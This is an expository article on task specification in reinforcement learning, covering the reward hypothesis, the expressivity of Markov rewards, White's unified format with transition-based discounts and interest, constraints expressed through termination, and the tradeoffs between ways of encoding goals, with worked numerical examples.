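# Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning: Rewards, Goals and Constraints in One Formalism

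## What it means to specify a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. Over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone must first express what they want the agent to do as rewards. Researchers can also specify a task as a goal to reach, a limit on some undesirable quantity, or a logical formula such as "eventually reach the charger and never enter the stairwell". Each of these has its own theory and algorithms. In 2017 the computer scientist Martha White proposed a common format for a large class of tasks, which separates the description of the task from the description of the surroundings.

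### Environment, policy and return

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls essentially the same object a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A task specification is whatever somebody adds to an environment to define which behaviour is better or acceptable, since the environment itself does not mark any state as better than another. An environment with a reward function and a discount factor is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

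A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a more general policy may also depend on what happened before. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation. An agent following a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, which is a particular sequence of states and actions.

A Markov reward is a number r(s, a, s′) that depends only on the latest transition: the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

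G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a constant between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two effects of discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at any given step. A policy's value function V(s) is its average return from state s onwards. Averaging V(s) over the starting states gives the policy's expected return J(π), which a standard agent tries to maximise.

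Expected return has a second form, which makes its limits easier to see. Fix a policy and count how often, on average, it makes each transition, with a transition at step t counting γᵗ instead of 1. These discounted counts are the policy's occupancy measure:

d(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

A given transition always pays the same Markov reward, whenever it occurs. Expected return is therefore the counts multiplied by the rewards and added up over all transitions:

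J(π) = Σ d(s, a, s′) · r(s, a, s′)

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this decomposition in its proofs. The environment and the policy together determine a list of counts, and the reward only defines a linear function of that list.

In an environment with a single state, two actions (knock and wait) and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted counts of the two actions always add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that knocks with probability 0.7 has expected counts of 7 and 3, so if knocking has a reward of 2 and waiting a reward of −1, its expected return is 14 − 3 = 11. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its action has expected counts of 5 and 5. So does an agent that tosses the coin once, at the start, and repeats the chosen action forever, although it either always knocks or never does. The two agents therefore have equal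 expected returns under every Markov reward, and a designer who cares about the difference between them cannot express it with such a reward unless the state also records what the agent did earlier.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what he called the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be regarded as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of the reward, a single number that the agent receives. His statement includes no discount, though most formal work adds one.

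If the reward hypothesis is true, a reward function is already a common format for specifying tasks, and goal conditions, constraints and logical formulas are just more convenient ways of writing a reward function. If it fails for some tasks, a common format must either include something besides a reward or leave those tasks out.

As stated, the reward hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute. Murphy observes that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped the field and argues that researchers should relax them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) look for the conditions under which it holds, stated as axioms on preferences, rather than trying to affirm or reject it outright.

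### Two questions: what the task is, and how to convey it

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of "task" that does not already assume a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, get one from a thought experiment with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first has a task in mind for Bob to learn, then writes a reward function for him to maximise. The first step raises what they call the task-definition question (what is a task?), and the second raises the task-expression question (which learning signal can convey the task to Bob?).

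They suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question only. Alice may know every detail of the environment and define her task in terms that Bob cannot perceive. She may think of it in English. She then translates the task into the language of reward, which raises the question of which tasks that language can express. Answering it requires first defining what counts as a task.

Reward can also serve as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn faster. Abel and colleagues consider only what a reward function defines, assuming that Bob succeeds in maximising it.

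Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the distinction in terms borrowed from linguistics. A reward function is syntax, and its meaning is the preference over policies that it induces. A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. In the knocking example, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2 and −1 changes each policy's expected return from J to 3J − 10. The ranking of policies stays the same, so on this view both reward functions specify the same task.

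Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies here, because the discounted counts total 10 for every policy. But when episodes can end, the total varies between policies, and adding 1 to the reward at each step can change the ranking by rewarding the agent for prolonging the episode.

### When does a reward express a task?

Suppose that Alice has defined her task and written a reward function. The table lists the main tests in the literature for whether the function expresses the task. The three middle rows and the last follow Abel and colleagues, who consider only deterministic policies, whereas Skalse and Abate rank all policies, including stochastic ones.

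| What the designer supplies | Test that the reward function must pass |
|---|---|
| One desired policy | No policy has a higher expected return than the desired one (a stricter version allows no ties) |
| A set of acceptable policies, "equal" version | All acceptable policies are optimal, and every other policy has a lower expected return |
| A set of acceptable policies, "range" version | Every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one |
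| An ordering of policies | Whenever one policy ranks above another, its expected return is higher; tied policies have equal expected returns |
| An ordering of trajectories of N steps | Whenever one trajectory ranks above another, its discounted N-step return is higher; tied trajectories have equal returns |

The first and most familiar test is whether a reward function can make the desired policy optimal. This test is very weak, because any deterministic stationary policy passes it in any environment. Suppose the agent receives a reward of +1 whenever it takes the desired policy's action in the current state, and −1 for any other action. If the interaction never ends, the desired policy's return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, since no step's reward exceeds 1, and each departure at step t lowers the return by 2γᵗ. Another policy can tie with the desired one only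 if the two differ only in states that the agent never reaches, a case that Abel and colleagues illustrate with a two-state environment.

Skalse and Abate use rewards of 0 and −1 instead of +1 and −1, which is safer because it also works when episodes end. With +1, an agent may gain by delaying the end of the episode. For example, the desired policy might walk five steps down a corridor and exit, while a wrong turn at the fifth step leads back to the start. At γ = 0.9, exiting gets a return of about 4.1, and taking the wrong turn every time gets about 6.8. With 0 and −1, the desired policy gets 0 and any departure from it gets less.

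The restriction to deterministic policies also matters because, as Skalse and Abate note, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the even mixture is optimal, so is always playing any one of the three moves.

A reward of this kind is useless as a specification for most purposes. To write it, Alice must already know the right action in every state, so she could just give Bob the policy. It also provides almost no useful information about policies other than the desired one. Abel and colleagues use a small grid from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, with one goal square and one square on fire, both of which end the episode. They regard walking into the fire as bad and staying at the start forever as neutral. The instruction "reach the goal as fast as possible" does not capture this distinction.

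The 0 and −1 reward gets this comparison backwards, giving a much higher return for walking into the fire than for staying at the start. Suppose that moves always succeed and γ is again 0.9. An agent that makes four correct moves and then two wrong ones into the fire has a return of about −1.25. An agent that stays at the start gets −1 at every step, for a return of −10. The reward still passes the first test, which requires only that the optimal policy be correct.

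Skalse and Abate argue that the error matters because Bob usually will not find the optimal policy. In complex environments, such as those in robotics, finding the globally optimal policy is typically infeasible. Training instead produces a suboptimal policy, and which one it produces depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal policies against each other. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies. This seems the right default for anyone who intends to train an agent on the specification, but it is more than one needs in a small, fully known environment where a planner can compute the optimum exactly.

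Sets of acceptable policies are an intermediate case, where a small change in the test can change whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions in each, in which Alice accepts every deterministic policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. A suitable reward exists under the range version, because giving the second action a lower reward than the first ranks the unacceptable policy last. No reward works under the equal version. If all the policies Alice accepts are optimal, then the second action is optimal in each state, so the policy that takes it in both states is optimal too.

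An ordering of trajectories, by contrast, ranks outcomes and ignores chance. It suits tasks in which the manner of success matters. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get to a halfway point within twenty. But the ordering alone does not determine which policy to prefer, because a policy in an environment produces a probability distribution over trajectories. If Alice ranks outcome x above y and y above z, we still don't know whether she would prefer y for certain or an even chance of x and z. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore start from preferences over such distributions, or lotteries.

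The test is simple to run in a small environment for any row of the table. For fixed occupancy measures, expected return is linear in the rewards, so each condition becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues therefore reduce the search for a reward function to a linear program. For a set of acceptable policies in the equal version, their algorithm computes the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then looks for rewards that give the acceptable policies the same expected return, strictly higher than that of these neighbours. It either returns such a reward function or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

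Abel and colleagues prove that for acceptable sets, policy orderings and trajectory orderings, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate the result for acceptable sets more strongly, as if every finite environment had such a task. That cannot be right as stated, because an environment with only one action has only one policy, so any reward expresses the task.

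Whether one formalism can express every task depends on what counts as expressing a task. If it means making one deterministic stationary policy optimal, Markov reward is sufficient in every finite environment, and the search for a unified formalism could stop there. If it means reproducing an ordering of policies, Markov reward fails for some tasks, and a reward that makes the right policy optimal may still rank the others in an unwanted order.

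## One format for episodic tasks, continuing tasks, options and predictions

Researchers who specify tasks by rewards have still written them down in several incompatible ways. In an episodic problem such as chess, each game ends before another begins, so the return is a sum over one game. In a continuing problem such as heating control, the controller runs indefinitely, so the return must be discounted to stay finite. Textbooks often give the two kinds of problem separate algorithms and proofs. White (2016), in *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, proposed one definition for both, which also covers options and general value functions, two constructions with their own vocabularies. The paper appeared in the 2017 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

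### The four parts of a task

White starts from an environment alone, without a reward or a discount. A task is then a tuple (𝒫, r, γ, i) on top of that environment:

- 𝒫 is the set of policies under consideration.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for a transition.
- γ(s, a, s′) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ for every transition.
- i(s) is the interest in state s, a number of 0 or more that expresses how much accuracy in that state matters.

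If 𝒫 contains a single policy, the task is to predict that policy's return. If it contains many, such as every policy that a given neural network can represent, the task is usually to find the best one. White calls both "tasks", although prediction doesn't involve ranking one behaviour above another.

The return multiplies each reward by the discounts of all the transitions before it:

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

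Here γₜ is short for γ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). If every discount is 0.99, this is the ordinary discounted return. If one of them is 0, every later term is 0, so the return stops there even though the agent keeps moving.

### Ending an episode with a discount of zero

White's simplest example is a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, where the agent can go left or right. It starts in s₁, every step has a reward of −1, and the episode ends when it goes right from s₃. In White's version this last move takes the agent back to s₁ with a discount of 0, and every other transition has a discount of 1. The values for a policy that always goes right follow by working backwards:

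V(s₃) = −1 + 0 · V(s₁) = −1

V(s₂) = −1 + 1 · V(s₃) = −2

V(s₁) = −1 + 1 · V(s₂) = −3

Each value is minus the number of steps left in the episode. The agent circles the chain forever, but the discount of zero means that rewards from the second lap don't count toward values in the first.

The classical method adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves, receiving a reward of 0 at every step. The return is the same, but the environment now contains a state that exists only because of the task. The agent also has no way to begin another episode, so in practice the software moves it back to s₁, which the formal model leaves out. Tasks that end in different places also need separate models. A robot learning to reach both the kitchen and the conference room of an office would need one model with an absorbing kitchen and another with an absorbing conference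 room, although the building is the same.

White keeps the reset but moves it from the task into the environment, so the chain now includes a transition from s₃ to s₁. That seems the better place for it, because if someone carries a robot back to its starting point, this is an event in the robot's surroundings, and other tasks can treat it like any other transition.

An older alternative makes the discount depend only on the state that the agent enters. In the chain, this fails wherever one puts the zero discount. If the discount is 0 on entering s₁, going right from s₃ correctly has a value of −1. But going left from s₂ also leads to s₁, so it too has a value of −1, when it should be −4 (one step back, then three to the end). Going right from s₂ has a value of −2, so an agent that maximises this return always turns back at s₂ and never reaches s₃. If the discount is 0 on entering s₃ instead,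 the always-right policy has values of −2, −1 and −3 in s₁, s₂ and s₃, when they should be −3, −2 and −1.

State-based discounts do work if one adds a state with a discount of zero between s₃ and s₁. White proves that any task with transition-based discounts has an equivalent task with state-based discounts in a larger environment. In the worst case, an environment with n states and |A| actions grows to |A|n² + n states, which is 21 for the chain, although one extra state is enough here. The two kinds of discount can therefore express the same tasks, but White's version has the advantage of leaving the environment unchanged. With state-based discounts, two learners with different discounts may need two different environments, and the learning algorithm must be designed not to waste capacity on states that do not exist in the original environment.

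Transition-based discounts also simplify the code. Temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn values from experience, moves the estimate for the current state towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At the end of an episode γ is 0, so the estimate moves towards r alone. The same line of code works for episodic and continuing tasks, without a special case for the last step.

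### Options and predictions as tasks

An option is a reusable piece of behaviour, such as "go to the door", that an agent can select as if it were a single action. It consists of a policy π, a termination function β(s) that gives the probability of stopping on arrival in s, and an initiation set of states where the option may start. White turns it into a task by setting γ(s, a, s′) = 1 − β(s′) and setting the interest to 1 in the initiation set and 0 elsewhere. The rewards are those of the surrounding problem.

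This works because one can read 1 − γ as the probability of stopping, just as with a constant discount. For the constant case, *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) adds a final state with a reward of 0 and makes every other state transition to it with probability 1 − γ.

The translation preserves the option's values but loses some of the information needed to run it. With an initiation set, the agent can't start the option outside that set, whereas an interest of 0 only means that accuracy in a state doesn't matter. White sensibly advises running the option only from the states of interest, since the agent will have learned poorly elsewhere, but the formalism doesn't enforce this. The stopping rule can also be lost when the surrounding problem has its own discount. A discount of 0.9 could mean that the option stops with probability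 0.1 at each step, or that it never stops and the problem discounts later rewards.

Work on options also uses the name "interest function" in a second sense, for a function that affects which options the agent can or does choose. *Options of Interest* (2020) uses learned interest functions to generalise initiation sets, and in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022), the interest is the probability that an option is available in a state.

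A general value function predicts any signal that the agent can observe. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) describes it as an ordinary value function in which an arbitrary signal, the "cumulant", replaces the reward, and a discount that depends on the state replaces the constant one. The user represents a predictive question by picking a signal, a discount function and a policy (*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). For example, if the signal is 1 at every step and the discount is 0 on reaching the charger and 1 elsewhere, the value is the expected number of steps to the charger.

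In White's format this is a task with one policy in 𝒫 and the signal in place of r. Transition-based discounts can express some predictive questions that are awkward to express with state-based ones. White's example is a taxi on a grid that predicts whether it will hit a wall. A collision leaves the taxi in the same state, so only the transition shows that it happened, because a movement action led from a state back to itself. Suppose the signal is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 0 for a collision and 0.9 otherwise. The value is then the probability that the taxi hits a wall before a random stop, which has a 10% chance of occurring after each collision-free step.

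An agent can learn many such predictions from one stream of experience, as in Horde, a 2011 architecture by Sutton and colleagues. The predictions share an environment and differ only in their signals, discounts and policies. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) uses the same approach for planning. Its models set the discount to 0 when the agent reaches a subgoal. The agent uses these models to estimate the reward and discounted time between subgoals, so it can plan over subgoals instead of single steps.

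### The taxi demonstration

White tested several discount functions on a taxi that must pick up a passenger at one platform on a five-by-five grid and drop them off at another. Every step has a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which has 0. Turning adds a penalty of 0.05 for a right turn, 0.1 for a left turn and 0.2 for reversing. These penalties double when a passenger is aboard. White computed the optimal policy under each discount function and compared the routes.

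Under hard termination the pickup has a discount of 0, so later rewards don't count. The taxi turns as little as possible on the way to the passenger, but then has to make two left turns with the passenger aboard. White reports a total reward of −8. Under soft termination the pickup has a discount of 0.1 and every other transition 0.99, so later rewards still count a little. The taxi makes an extra turn on the way to the passenger but leaves in a better direction, and its total reward is −7.7.

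White also tried a state-based discount, which is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. The taxi picks up the passenger, then repeatedly drives one square away and returns, never making the delivery. Returning to the platform discounts all later negative rewards to 0, just as returning to s₁ does in the chain.

The costs in White's description do not reproduce her totals. Adding them up along the two published routes gives −8.35 for soft termination and −8.5 for hard termination, so soft termination still does better, but by half the published margin. The discount of 0.1 doesn't fit the stated costs either. The better route costs 0.05 more before the pickup and saves 0.2 after it. A discount of 0.1 reduces that saving to 0.02, so the taxi should still take the worse route. It would switch only if the discount at pickup were above roughly 0.25. The experiment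 may have used different costs from those in the text. White's general point still holds, because hard termination makes the taxi ignore a cost it will later incur, but her figures are best read as an illustration.

White also ran the taxi with a range of constant discounts, and several of these taxis did not get close enough to a passenger or destination to complete the job. In theory, a constant discount close to 1 should lead to the better route, since nothing ends at the pickup. White attributes the failures to numerical imprecision, because small differences in turning costs are hard to detect in a long sum of negative rewards. She suggests that splitting a problem into subtasks could make it easier to learn. This claim is about solving a task, and the format could express the task equally well without the split.

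### The discount is part of the task

The hard and soft versions of the taxi problem have the same environment and rewards and differ only in the discount at pickup, yet White's two taxis drive different routes. The choice of discount therefore partly determines what the agent should do.

Practitioners often treat the discount as a technical setting, and White shows when that is justified. If the discount γ is constant, averaging a policy's values over the states it visits in the long run gives its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Changing γ then rescales every policy's score by the same factor and does not change their ranking. This argument fails if the discount varies between transitions, or if one measures return from a fixed starting state, as most people do. For example, a reward of 2 ten steps from now is worth 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99, so it is worth more than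 an immediate reward of 1 only at the higher γ.

*ProCredit* (2026) documents the effect in agents built on language models, which work through a task over several turns. At a discount of 0.95, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.60 ten turns earlier and 0.21 thirty turns earlier. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns on tasks of every difficulty and lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones. Part of the reason is that discounting favours the shorter of two successful attempts, even when their final scores are equal. This is not the full explanation, because applying discounting only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded produced an intermediate effect in a model with 9 billion parameters and almost none in one with 4 billion.

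Varying the discount can also express preferences that a Markov reward with a fixed discount cannot. In the knocking example, a fixed discount gives equal expected returns to an agent that tosses a coin at every step and one that tosses it only once. Suppose instead that both actions have a reward of 1, but knocking has a discount of 0.9 and waiting has a discount of 0.5. Always knocking then has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and always waiting has a return of 2, so tossing once has an expected return of 6. Tossing at every step gives an average discount of 0.7 and an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. The designer can therefore distinguish the two agents without adding memory to the state. White offers variable discounts as a useful generalisation, and Silviu Pitis later derived them from assumptions about preferences.

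### One proof for both kinds of task

A common format is more useful if theorems carry over with it. White's main theoretical result concerns the Bellman operator T, which takes a guess v at the value of every state and returns a new guess:

(Tv)(s) = Σ π(s, a) · Pr(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) · v(s′)]

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions and next states. The true values are the ones that T leaves unchanged. T is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most some factor s below 1. In that case, T leaves only one set of values unchanged, and applying T repeatedly to any guess leads to it. With a constant discount γ below 1, this factor is at most γ. In an episodic task like the chain, almost every discount is 1, so the usual argument doesn't apply.

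White requires only that the policy sometimes makes a transition with a discount below 1. She argues that T is then a contraction if one measures the distance between two guesses by giving each state a weight equal to how often the policy visits it. From this she derives a bound for problems with too many states to store a separate value for each, where the algorithm must fit some simpler function instead:

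error of the learned values ≤ 1/(1 − s) × error of the best fit available

The factor s depends on the trace parameter λ, which sets how much the algorithm relies on the rewards it later observes rather than on its own estimate for the next state. At λ = 0 it uses only the next reward and that estimate. White computed s for a taxi that acts at random, and the last column follows from her figures.

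| Trace parameter λ | s in the episodic taxi task | 1/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 0.903 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.483 | 1.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.086 | 1.1 |

Without traces, the bound guarantees only that the error of the learned values is at most 91 times that of the best fit, which is too weak to be of much practical use. At λ = 0.99, the error is at most about twice that of the best fit. A constant discount of 0.99 gives almost the same figures (s = 0.990 without traces, 0.497 at λ = 0.99), and hard and soft termination at pickup give identical ones. The choice of λ affected the bound much more than adding further endings to the task did.

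The contraction claim is too strong, and White's chain is a counterexample. An agent that always goes right visits all three states equally often. If two guesses differ only in the value of s₂, then after one application of T they differ by the same amount in the value of s₁. The distance hasn't shrunk, so without traces s is 1 and the bound is infinite. Starting from zeros, T still reaches the correct values of −3, −2 and −1 in three rounds. White's condition is enough to guarantee a unique answer and eventual convergence, but not progress in every round.

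Her second choice of weights solves this. It comes from emphatic temporal-difference learning, which gives more weight to a state if the values of other states depend on it. In the chain, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and s falls to about 0.82. White also prefers these weights because, under visit frequencies, T may not be a contraction when λ varies between transitions, even with a constant discount. She gives a two-state example of this.

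*AdaGamma* (2026) proves a simpler contraction result for state-dependent discounts. It measures distance by the largest difference in any state, and T multiplies that distance by at most β. This requires every discount to be at most β, with β below 1, so the result does not cover undiscounted episodes such as the chain.

### Interest as a weight on errors

White credits the interest function to a 2010 paper by Maei and Sutton and to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), which she wrote with Sutton and Rupam Mahmood. Researchers had typically assumed that accuracy in a state matters in proportion to how often the state occurs. The 2015 paper lets the user specify an interest in each state, and multiplies the state's squared error by both that interest and the state's frequency.

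Suppose the agent always goes right, so the true values are −3, −2 and −1, but the algorithm can store only one number for the whole chain. The best number is −2 with equal interest in all states and −3 with interest only in s₁. If the algorithm can store a separate value for each state, all three values are exact and the interest makes no difference. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) shows similarly that the weighting of states does not matter if the learner can represent a policy that is best in every state.

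Interest thus allocates limited accuracy and doesn't express what the designer wants the agent to achieve. It can still affect behaviour when the available policies are too simple to be good everywhere, because it determines where the agent does well. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) uses interest this way, to separate how often a situation occurs in the data from how much it influences learning.

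### Limits of the format

In the abstract of a talk on the subject, White describes the benefits of the format as "specifying a broader class of policy evaluation questions" and unifying the theory. Every setting that White brings together already scored behaviour by an expected sum of rewards or of some other signal, so the format doesn't change the case for or against the reward hypothesis. A designer must still find a reward and a discount that express the purpose, and the tuple doesn't guarantee that they exist.

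It also has no place for a constraint, such as a rule that a robot may exceed its torque limit at most 1% of the time. In robotics, however, several groups have used the discount to discourage violations. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with a termination probability δ, which is 0 while the robot respects all its limits and grows with the size of the worst violation. They multiply the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, so in White's terms the reward becomes (1 − δ)r and the discount becomes γ(1 − δ). A termination in this method reduces future rewards without resetting the environment, so the simulated robot keeps moving after a violation. They present the method as a refinement of the common practice of ending an episode when a robot does something undesirable. They had to adapt their training software because it accepted only yes-or-no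 terminations.

In simulation on flat ground, their robot violated its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an existing constrained-learning method, and collected more reward. A version that cut off all future reward at any violation learned nothing useful and earned an average reward of 0. *SoloParkour* (2024) applies the same scheme to a robot that moves by vision. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses a similar discount, but to model an outside party, such as a human supervisor, who may stop the agent as costs accumulate. Its state has to include the accumulated cost because the chance of being stopped depends on it.

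In the most recent comparison, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (*LoComposition*, 2026) trained another four-legged robot on rough terrain. With limits expressed through the discount, the robot broke its most frequently violated limit in 0.50% of time steps, compared with 1.9% with penalties in the reward and 53.4% with no limits. The advantage over penalties is less certain than the advantage over no limits, because the penalty result rests on three training runs, against twelve for the discount, and only one of the three penalty sizes tried produced a stable gait.

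Putting a limit into the discount penalizes violations but doesn't cap them, so an agent will still break the limit if the reward for doing so is high enough. The penalty also works only when future rewards are positive, which Chane-Sane and colleagues assume. In White's chain every step has a reward of −1, so an agent could gain by violating a limit and shrinking its future negative rewards. Chane-Sane and colleagues' method rescales δ throughout training by the largest recent violations, and for most limits it raises the maximum termination probability from 0.05 to 0.25. If the discount is part of the task, their robot's task therefore changes while it learns.

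## Goals written as rewards and discounts

Designers can write even a simple task, such as getting a robot to its charger, as rewards and discounts in several ways, and these can make different routes optimal. Part of the difficulty is that "goal" has two meanings. In the reward hypothesis, it covers any purpose, so maximising any return counts as pursuing a goal. In planning, an older branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions in advance, a goal is a condition that the agent either satisfies or doesn't. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) contrasts agents built on the two ideas. A goal-directed agent succeeds if it satisfies the condition, while a decision-theoretic agent has no explicit goals and succeeds to the degree that it obtains utility. From here on, "goal" has the planners' meaning.

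### Reaching, avoiding, maintaining and repeating

Goals differ in when a condition has to hold. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) sorts several standard test problems this way. In mountain car, a car must reach the top of a hill once. In cart-pole, a cart must never drop the pole balanced on it. In pendulum swing-up, the agent must get a pendulum upright and then keep it there. A fourth kind of goal is to visit the same place again and again, as a patrol robot must.

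Avoidance can be encoded as a reward of −1 and a discount of 0 at the first failure. If all other discounts are 1, the expected return is minus the probability of ever failing. Maintenance is usually encoded as a reward of 1 for every step in which the condition holds.

Repeated goals are harder to express this way. Suppose a robot must keep coming back to its charger forever, and gets a reward of 1 for each step there. At a discount of 0.9, a robot that sits on the charger for 20 steps and then leaves for good has a discounted return of 8.8, while one that comes back every tenth step forever has a discounted return of 0.6. The discounted return favors early time at the charger, even if the robot never comes back.

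Dropping the discount creates another problem. Suppose one action always keeps a pendulum upright and another has a one-in-a-million chance of letting it fall at each step. Over an unlimited time the second action fails with probability 1, so a learner must distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step from zero. Littman and colleagues point out that, in general, no fixed number of trials is enough to do this. They instead let the requirement to keep the pendulum upright expire at random. If it has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, the second action satisfies it with a probability of about 0.99999, so choosing that action by mistake barely reduces the chance of success.

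### Three routes to one goal

Three encodings are common when the task is to reach a goal. All three end the return when the agent arrives, which in White's format means a discount of 0 on the transition into the goal.

- With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount γ below 1 for each step, arriving after T steps is worth γᵀ. The agent maximises the expected value of γᵀ.
- With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, the return is −T, so the agent minimises the expected time to arrival.
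- With a reward of 1 on arrival and no discount, the expected return is the probability of arrival.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes two typical ways to express a goal as a reward: a reward on arrival or a constant penalty until arrival. Planning researchers call the first MAXPROB when it is undiscounted, and *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) writes it as a cost of −1 on reaching the final state and 0 otherwise.

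Suppose a robot can take one of three routes to a goal. Route A always takes 10 steps. Route B takes 1 step with probability 0.9, but otherwise the robot gets stuck and never arrives. Route C takes either 1 step or 21 steps, with equal probability.

| Specification | Route A | Route B | Route C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 on arrival, discount 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.50 | B, C, A |
| −1 per step, no discount | −10 | −∞ | −11 | A, C, B |
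| Reward 1 on arrival, no discount | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | A and C tie, then B |
| −1 per step, discount 0.9 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −5.0 | B, C, A |

The first row also applies the discount to the arriving step. White's return does not discount the first reward, so using it would divide all three values by 0.9 without changing their order.

These are different tasks. Route B strands the robot one time in ten, so it doesn't suit a designer who wants the robot to arrive, yet it clearly has the highest value at a discount of 0.9. Route C also has a higher value than route A at this discount, although C takes longer on average, because arriving at step 1 instead of step 11 adds 0.59 to its value, while arriving at step 21 instead of step 11 subtracts only 0.20. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, explain this by showing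 that discounting models an agent that is optimistic in the face of uncertainty. They considered robots near staircases and steep slopes, where arriving matters more than speed. They show that the undiscounted step penalty always selects a plan that is certain to reach the goal, if one exists. Neither encoding guarantees this with a discount.

The first and last rows have the same order because a discounted penalty of 1 per step adds up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) by the time of arrival, so minimising the expected penalty is the same as maximising the expected value of γᵀ. The two rewards specify the same task, but one can make it much easier to learn than the other. Earlier analyses had found that an agent with no initial knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal, even without randomness. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed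 Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising each action makes the problem tractable. This is probably because a penalty makes the actions an agent has already tried look worse than untried ones, whereas a reward on arrival gives it no information until it first reaches the goal.

Both undiscounted encodings also have weaknesses. The step penalty works only if failure doesn't end the episode. If the robot on route B falls down the stairs and the simulation stops, its return is −1 whether it arrives or falls, and B becomes the best route. If every route carries some risk of getting stuck, they all have a return of −∞, so the penalty can't distinguish between them.

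Maximising the probability of arrival sets no limit on how long the agent takes. Waiting one step before setting off is as good as setting off now, so waiting looks optimal at every step and the agent may never arrive.

### Choosing the discount

A discount closer to 1 brings the first encoding nearer to what the designer wants. Route A ranks above route C once the discount exceeds about 0.980, and above route B once it exceeds about 0.988. But these thresholds depend on the routes. At 0.99, a route that is certain to reach the goal ranks above route B if it takes 10 steps but below it if it takes 12.

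Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that for any two policies with different probabilities of reaching the goal, a high enough discount factor favours the likelier one, given a suitable reward for reaching it. They also prove that any fixed discount factor favours the less likely policy in some problem. A designer who wants one specification for many environments therefore can't guarantee a preference for the likelier policy by fixing the discount factor at 0.999.

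Freire and Delgado don't think probability should always come first, either. In their example, someone wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. They can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge, or walk part of the way and swim. If they put probability first, they always choose the bridge, however small the risk of swimming from a point far upstream. Freire and Delgado instead score each outcome by a utility that falls with cost, plus a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal. If the utility lies between 0 and 1, any K above 1 ranks every success above every failure.

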